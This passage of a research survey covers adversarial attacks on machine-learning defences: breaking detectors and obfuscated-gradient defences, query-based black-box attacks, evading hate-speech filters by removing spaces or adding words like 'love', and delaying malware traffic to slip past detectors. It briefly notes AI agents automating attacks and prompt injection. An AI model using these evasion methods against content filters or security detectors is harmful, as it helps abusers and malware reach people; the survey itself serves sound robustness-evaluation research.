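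Suppose an altered 7 has a logit of 6 for "3", 5 for "7" and less for the other digits. The classifier already labels it "3". If D is 0.5, the eleventh score is 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is the highest, so the detector rejects the image. The loss ℓ is 9 − 6 = 3, and the search continues. Once further changes bring D down to −0.5, the eleventh score is 0.5 × 6 = 3. Now "3" has the highest of the eleven scores, ℓ is 0, and the detector accepts the image while the classifier still labels it "3". (The formula assumes that the largest logit is positive.) The attack on this merged function succeeded every time, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

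Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on a real difference between adversarial and ordinary images, but the difference came from the data set. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a sum of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. The last components were larger in adversarial digits than in ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the pictures. Each MNIST digit sits in the centre of a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the last 74 of the 784 components account for practically none of the variation. An ordinary attack changes border pixels slightly, which makes those components unusually large. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such empty border. On MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by changing only the leading components.

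The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. Feinman and colleagues ran each image through the network many times, using dropout to switch off a random set of units each time, and rejected the image if the output probabilities varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked with the same kind of merged function that had defeated Gong's detector, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Their loss was at fault because the detector's measure of variation depends on probabilities, so it changed by orders of magnitude during the search and no value of c worked.

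Carlini and Wagner then dropped the merged function and instead fixed a number of random versions of the network and added up the ordinary loss ℓ over all of them. If every version labels the image "3", the output hardly varies and the detector accepts the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times as much distortion as an attack on an undefended network, but people still could not see the changes. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported a fairly strong defence only because their attack was poor.

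### Five recommendations

Carlini and Wagner ended with advice for anyone proposing a defence:

1. Test it with the strongest known attacks. FGSM and JSMA are useful as a first check, but most detectors that caught them failed against stronger attacks.
2. Show that an attacker who knows the defence cannot evade it. This means writing a loss that covers the whole defence and minimising it with a strong iterative attack.
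3. For a detector, report both the share of adversarial examples it catches and its rate of false alarms. An accuracy of 60% could describe a useful detector that never rejects an ordinary image, or a useless one that rejects many.
4. Test on more than MNIST.
5. Release the source code. The code for seven of the ten detectors was unavailable even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

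They conceded that much of this may seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined had followed none of it.

### Obfuscated gradients

The Carlini–Wagner attack grew out of work on defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues' defence in which a network learns from the output probabilities of another network. The trained network has very large logits, so its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, where gradients are too small for many attacks to follow. Carlini and Wagner introduced their attack in 2016, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It broke distilled networks as reliably as ordinary ones, because distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

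The same thing happened on a larger scale two years later. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for designs that deprive an attacker of a useful gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

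Some of these defences contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They called this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Other defences add randomness, which makes any single gradient misleading, so the attacker averages the gradients from many random draws. A third group repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. Against these defences, the attacker can search among images that the repeated calculation leaves unchanged.

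Thermometer encoding, a defence with steps by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Under Buckman and colleagues' own attack, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with slopes when calculating the gradient and reduced the accuracy to 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to give 80%, but their attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding.

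The original results for thermometer encoding suggested that the direct attack was not working properly. It cut accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples transferred from another network cut it to 67%, even though the direct attack uses more information. Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of this problem: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or the attack fails even when the attacker can change the image without limit.

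Carlini and Wagner had considered randomness the most promising direction after their study of detectors. The 2018 results made it look less promising, because an attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced one randomised defence to 0% accuracy. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what it had claimed.

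### Defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

Researchers proposing new defences quickly took up part of this advice. Almost none had tried an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues also attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for all defences, but they chose before they knew the outcomes and reported every case. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

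Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had minimised a loss that did not match the goal, so even a perfect search could have ended with an image the defence handled correctly. Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining several of the defences with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. They allowed that some versions of the underlying ideas might improve robustness.

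At AISec the same year, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) examined a defence that had seemed to withstand even attackers who knew exactly how it worked, in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* The defence trains many networks, each on images transformed in a different way, and combines their predictions by voting, so a change to an image that fools one network should not fool most of the others.

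Liao and colleagues started with 14 networks trained on shifted, flipped or rotated MNIST digits. An attacker can compute a change for one network, then reverse that network's transformation to apply the change to the original image. Their first attack targets the network whose adversarial examples most often fool the rest. Their second computes a change for every network not yet fooled and combines these changes, stopping when the total exceeds 30% of the image's L2 length. When built on PGD, the second attack cut the accuracy of majority voting from 99.70% to 16.65%.

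Ensembles with irreversible transformations, such as blurring or compression, did better, keeping about 50% accuracy under PGD. Adding more networks made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the robustness came from the irreversible transformations rather than the voting. But both of their adaptive attacks depend on reversing the transformation, so they tested these ensembles only with examples transferred from an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues had already beaten JPEG compression, which is irreversible, by calculating gradients as if it left the image unchanged. The 50% figure may therefore be too high.

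### Restricted attackers and the cost of an attack

Some defenders reply that no real attacker knows everything. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know how they transformed each image before classifying it. Under this assumption, their defences were 18 to 24 times as robust against DeepFool as a version of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the method but not its random choices, and reduced the accuracy of the strongest version to 0%. Guo and colleagues answered that the defence might work better if the attacker did not fully know the details of "quilting", a step that rebuilds the image from patches of clean images.

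Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, such as the parameters, but they think a convincing test should still let the attacker query the model and know its structure and training method. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against adaptive attackers of different strengths who lacked white-box access.

How much secrecy a test should assume depends on its purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes protecting against a real adversary and measuring the gap between machines and people among the reasons for testing. A company protecting a product may be able to keep its methods secret for a while. Secrecy doesn't help measure the gap, because it does not change what the network has learned.

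A related reply is that a defence is useful if attacking it takes a lot of computing time or labour. One ICLR 2018 paper on a randomised defence had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out by sampling. They also argued that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That argument is convincing for small differences in computing time, but less so when an attacker needs millions of images or when experts must first design an adaptive attack. The expert labour is probably the greater obstacle, and the amount required depends on how much of the work a machine can do.

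### Automated attacks and recent evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automated part of the work with a tool that assembles attacks from common building blocks. On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the rest.

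AI agents can do more of the work of tailoring an attack to a defence, because they can read the defence's code and write the attack. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured this on published image defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the defences in their original code and 87% of a set rewritten as clear teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%.

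Much of the difference between the two sets came from the state of the research code. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable defences with public code, but could not get most of them to run after a few hours' work on each. They ended up with 51 working versions from 46 papers. A defence counted as broken if an attack cut its accuracy to less than half its normal level. In an early round of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 into usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library. Obfuscated gradients were a more fundamental obstacle, since the agents never found the right fix for them. Some versions were simplified or poorly tuned, so a break in this benchmark does not settle the value of a defence.

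In that early round, running an agent cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, far less than an expert's time. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 published ones. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong, although attacks still need tailoring to each defence.

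Defenders' own testing has improved less evenly. *Position*, whose authors include Carlini and Tramèr, argues that many evaluations still lack rigour and that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved. Recent papers on purification, which cleans an image before classifying it, partly support this view. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which AutoAttack, the standard test, overestimated the robustness of purifiers based on image generators. The cause was again obfuscated gradients, and *AMRM-Pure* uses a version of the test that computes the full gradient. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fixed tests also often overstate defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

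*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies images on web pages that AI agents visit. Its main tests assume an attacker who does not know the defence, but it also reports an adaptive attack that uses BPDA and averages over random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018. That attack removed most of the robustness of two of the transformations, including JPEG compression.

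## Attacks with less access, and attacks on inputs other than images

Most of the attacks that broke defences in 2017 and 2018 followed gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model. Query attacks, which use only the model's answers, are a useful additional test because people who attack an online service usually see nothing else. They can also expose a defence that merely hides its gradients, because the defence's outputs still depend on its inputs.

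### Estimating gradients from outputs

At the 2017 workshop, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) presented a query attack in *ZOO*. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values. ZOO solves the same problem as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the attacker cannot see the logits, so the loss f(x) uses the logarithms of the network's output probabilities instead. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so if the network returns all its probabilities, the attacker has the same loss as in the Carlini–Wagner attack and lacks only its gradient.

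ZOO estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. A coordinate is a single colour value of a single pixel. The attacker raises it by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ selects coordinate i, and Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. If the loss is 5.00002 with the value raised by h and 4.99998 with it lowered by h, the difference is 0.00004. Dividing by 2h, or 0.0002, gives a slope of 0.2, so the attacker should lower this value. The method needs precise outputs, because a service that rounded its scores to two decimal places would hide a difference this small.

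Estimating the slope along each coordinate takes two queries. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 coordinates, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack of 200 steps would take about 107 million. Chen and colleagues avoided computing full gradients by using coordinate descent, which picks a coordinate at random, estimates the slope along it, and updates that coordinate immediately. In practice, they updated 128 coordinates at a time.

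ZOO also searches fewer dimensions. It looks for a pattern of changes of 32 × 32 pixels, with 3,072 values, and enlarges it to cover the image, rather than choosing a change for every pixel separately. A pattern this coarse may not succeed, so for hard cases ZOO moves on to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 pixels. At these finer sizes, it samples more often from the regions that have already changed most, which usually lie near the main object.

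The table gives the success rates. The last column is for a transfer attack that trained a substitute model, starting from 150 images, and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on it.

| Task | White-box Carlini–Wagner | ZOO | Transfer from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| MNIST, chosen label | 100% | 98.9% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 25.3% |
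| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 100% | 96.8% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 100% | 88.9% | – |

On the two sets of small images, ZOO needed about as much distortion as the white-box attack. On ImageNet it needed about three times as much, but the changes were still hard to see. Chen and colleagues stopped each ImageNet attack after 192,000 coordinate estimates, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take.

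Producing a chosen label on ImageNet was much harder, and Chen and colleagues reported only one example. They took a photograph of a bagel on which the simpler attack had failed and made the network label it "grand piano". The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds of 128 coordinates each, or about 3.9 million queries. It failed when they kept the pattern at one size throughout.

### Cutting the number of queries

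Later attacks saved queries by testing all the pixels together. Ilyas and colleagues added a random pattern δ to the whole image, subtracted the same pattern, and compared the target label's probability J in the two cases. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

g ≈ (1/σn) Σₖ [ J(x + σδₖ) − J(x − σδₖ) ] δₖ

The number σ sets the strength of the noise, and n is the number of queries, two for each pattern. A single pair of queries gives a little information about every pixel.

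Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, combined this estimate with two other ways to reduce the number of queries. They started from a plain grey image, which has no features of a real class for the attack to overcome. They also searched for a 64 × 64 pixel patch and tiled it across the image. They got the network to assign the image to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in turn, using 1,701 queries per class on average.

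Their result is not directly comparable with the bagel attack, because the altered image no longer has to resemble a photograph. But Du and colleagues also ran the older attacks from the same grey image:

| Attack, starting from grey | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 99.7% | 111,218 |
| ZOO, distortion unrestricted | 99.6% | 77,513 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 100% | 3,948 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, distortion unrestricted | 100% | 3,770 |
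| Du and colleagues | 100% | 1,701 |

Most of the reduction in queries came from replacing single coordinates with random patterns. Allowing any amount of distortion cut ZOO's queries by 30% but cut those of the method by Ilyas and colleagues by less than 5%. The grey starting image probably mattered more, since the Ilyas method needs a median of over 10,000 queries on real photographs.

Du and colleagues also attacked a commercial food-recognition service, Clarifai, which returned only its highest-scoring labels. The service first labelled the grey image "vegetable". After about 5,000 queries, which would have cost about $6, it labelled the altered image "apple" with 90% confidence.

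A year later, in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) cut the number of queries further while still requiring the result to look like a given photograph. They assumed that the service returned only its top label and that label's score. Their attack, PRISM, starts from a picture that already has the wrong label, such as "dog", and moves it step by step towards the picture the attacker wants people to see. At each step, about ten publicly available networks supply a gradient that keeps the image in the "dog" class. These steps use no queries because the attacker runs the public networks privately and contacts the service only when the image is close enough to its goal.

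Juuti and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks with 100 images each. The method of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded for 88% to 94% of the images, using 29,000 to 44,000 queries on average. A version of PRISM that used a random subset of the public networks at each step succeeded for 75% to 96%, with a median of 11 to 14 queries. An attacker succeeded for 94% to 100% of the images by trying a plain transfer attack first, then two versions of PRISM, and then the method of Ilyas and colleagues only if the others failed.

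The low query counts depend on having public networks similar to the target. When Juuti and colleagues attacked VGG16, adding the similar network VGG11 to the ensemble raised the success rate from 54% to 85%. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service trained on private data with different labels, took more effort. The team needed about 500 queries, costing $0.60, to make it label a photograph of two skiers as a member of the dog family, and estimated that an earlier attack had taken 20,000. The earlier attackers' image no longer worked on the service, which also became harder to fool between January and May 2019.

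### Substitutes for defences that hide gradients

An attack that uses queries instead of gradients can still fail against a defence that hides gradients. A change as small as 0.0001 usually does not alter a thermometer encoding, for example, so ZOO would get identical outputs from its two queries and estimate a slope of zero.

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, got around this by adding much larger random noise. They made copies of the images they wanted to alter, with several levels of noise, and recorded the defended network's logits for each copy. They then trained an ordinary network to reproduce those logits. This substitute has usable gradients and has learned how the defended network responds around each image. The attacker runs the Carlini–Wagner attack on the substitute and checks each candidate against the real defence.

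Noise made the substitute much more useful. Against an undefended MNIST network, the attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 1.57 with noisy copies and 3.10 without them. A white-box attack needed 1.25.

Hashemi and colleagues tried the method on four defences. They compared it with two weaker attacks. One trained a substitute using only the target's labels, and the other transferred adversarial examples from a group of ordinary networks. The last column gives the better of the two results, with mean L2 distortion in brackets.

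| Defence | Success with noisy substitutes | Best weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification, which blanks out half the pixels | 100% (2.13) | 93% (6.31) |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 100% (2.79) | 69% (13.12) |
| SafetyNet, a detector that rounds the network's inner outputs | 98% (3.37) | 17% (5.58) |
| Defense-GAN, which redraws each image with an image generator | 80% (4.00) | 18% (6.33) |

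A defender who tried only the weaker attacks could have concluded that SafetyNet and Defense-GAN were fairly secure. The result for Defense-GAN comes from only 15 images, because each query was slow. A different attack, which trained its substitute model on noisy images with their correct labels, fooled Defense-GAN on all 100 images tested.

Thermometer encoding may still have had some effect, despite the 100% attack success rate. Researchers usually test such networks by changing each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 levels, which limits the total L2 distortion of a CIFAR-10 image to 1.74. The successful attacks needed 2.79 on average, so many of them exceeded this limit.

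The method is better suited to evaluating defences than to attacking online services. It needs many queries and access to the logits, which a service has little reason to reveal. For thermometer encoding, Hashemi and colleagues trained four substitutes on 80,000 noisy images each, which required 320,000 queries before the attack itself began.

### Hate-speech filters

Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel colours can, so Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, looked for changes to hateful messages that left them readable to a person. They tested seven published hate-speech detectors, and their attacks needed neither gradients nor queries.

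The six changes were easy to automate. One swapped two letters inside a word, because people notice the first and last letters most. Another replaced letters with similar-looking digits. The others added or removed spaces, or put harmless words at the end. The table gives the results for two detectors as F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful messages a detector flags with the share of flagged messages that are hateful. A perfect score is 1. "Retrained" means that the training data also included messages altered in the same way.

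| Change | Letter-based model | Retrained | Word-based model | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words from non-hateful messages added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

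Word-based models did worst because they look up whole words. Without spaces, a message becomes one long word that was not in the training data. Retraining cannot fix this, since every new message produces a different long word. A letter-based model still recognises most of the short letter sequences in its training data.

Adding harmless words works because the detectors weigh hateful words against innocent ones, even though pleasant words do not make a threat harmless. Gröndahl and colleagues both added a harmless word and removed spaces, turning "you are an idiot" into something like "youareanidiot love". The F1 scores of the word-based models fell to 0.01 or less, while the two letter-based models still scored 0.52 and 0.55.

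The same method worked on Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for "toxicity". It lowered the scores of nine insulting sentences from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. Google had already made Perspective more resistant to an earlier attack that used hand-made misspellings, but that did not protect it from this one.

### Malware traffic and malware files

Attacks on malware detectors have to leave the malware working. In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, Novo and Morla (2020) studied messages between malware and the server that controls it. The messages are encrypted, so the detector relies on 86 statistics about each connection, such as its duration and the number of packets. FGSM can compute new values for all 86, but the attacker then has to produce real packets with those values.

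Novo and Morla assumed that the attacker would not rewrite the malware but could place a small program between it and the network. That program can hold back the last packets or add new ones, but it cannot shorten a connection or remove packets the malware needs. The attacks became less successful as the rules came closer to this situation:

| What the attacker may change | Malicious connections missed |
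|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% |
| All 86 statistics, up or down | 95.0% |
| Duration only, up or down | 58.8% |
| Duration only, upwards | 35.5% |
| Duration only, upwards, in recorded packets | 26.1% |

Most of the fall came from restricting which statistics could change and in which direction. The last step, moving from calculated statistics to actual packet recordings, accounted for another nine points, probably because delaying packets also changed other statistics.

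Even so, a realistic attacker might do much better than 26.1%. When Novo and Morla let FGSM increase most of the basic counts and timings, the detector missed 83.7% of malicious connections. Making each connection last 100 times as long, which requires no gradients, raised the figure to 91.9%. They apparently ran these two tests on the statistics alone, so packet recordings might again give lower figures. A long delay also has a drawback for the attacker, since the malware may contact its server less often.

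*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer et al., 2020) reports on a contest among nine teams. Some submitted malware altered to look harmless, others submitted neural networks meant to recognise it, and neither side knew the other's methods in advance. GRAMS came first in both parts of the contest. It searches directly over features that are either present or absent, which cannot change by the tiny amounts a gradient describes. Nine teams are too few to rank methods reliably, but the secrecy gave the contest an advantage over a defender's own tests, in which the same people usually choose both the defence and the attack.

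### Are small pixel changes a realistic test?

Critics object that small pixel changes are a poor model of what real attackers do. Du and colleagues argue that how an adversarial image looks often does not matter. Someone trying to unlock a face-recognition system may have no photograph of the owner to start from, and no person may be watching. People who post hateful messages do not need to hide their misspellings, as long as readers can understand the messages.

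Real attackers may also prefer methods based on knowledge of the system. *SCRAP* (Solano and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of attack on software that recognises users by how they move a mouse: standard adversarial attacks and synthetic replays of mouse movements. The replays transferred better between different kinds of model and were harder to defend against.

The usual reply is that small changes are a minimal test. An attacker who can alter a photograph in any way can also alter it slightly, so a network that fails against small changes fails against this attacker too. Small changes also make it easy to judge whether the original label still applies, because a barely altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. If a test is meant to measure the gap between machines and people, it does not matter whether a criminal would use the attack.

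This reply is sound for images, but it assumes that the attacker can make the small changes in the test. Novo and Morla's attacker could not make most of them, so the detector's 95% failure rate is weak evidence about its security. After they retrained the detector on these unrealistic examples, in which all 86 statistics could change, it missed only 0.1% of them, but it missed 97.6% of the connections that lasted 100 times as long, slightly more than before. Retraining on increases in duration, packets and bytes reduced that figure to 0.4%, although the detector still missed 96.9% of connections when the attacker changed a wider range of statistics on the server's side. A defender of such a system needs to work out first what an attacker can change, and to consider large changes as well as small ones.

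Work from 2026 gives some support to both sides. Malware researchers now consider robustness together with practical requirements. *EXE-Bench* (2026) ranks Windows malware detectors by trade-offs that affect real-world use, and *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) considers accuracy, efficiency and robustness together. Prompt injection, the subject of *AutoDojo*, does not require small changes, because the attacker can write whatever text the AI agent will read. But web-browsing agents give attackers a practical reason to alter images slightly, because an image on a public page, as in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, may have to mislead the agent while looking ordinary to human visitors.
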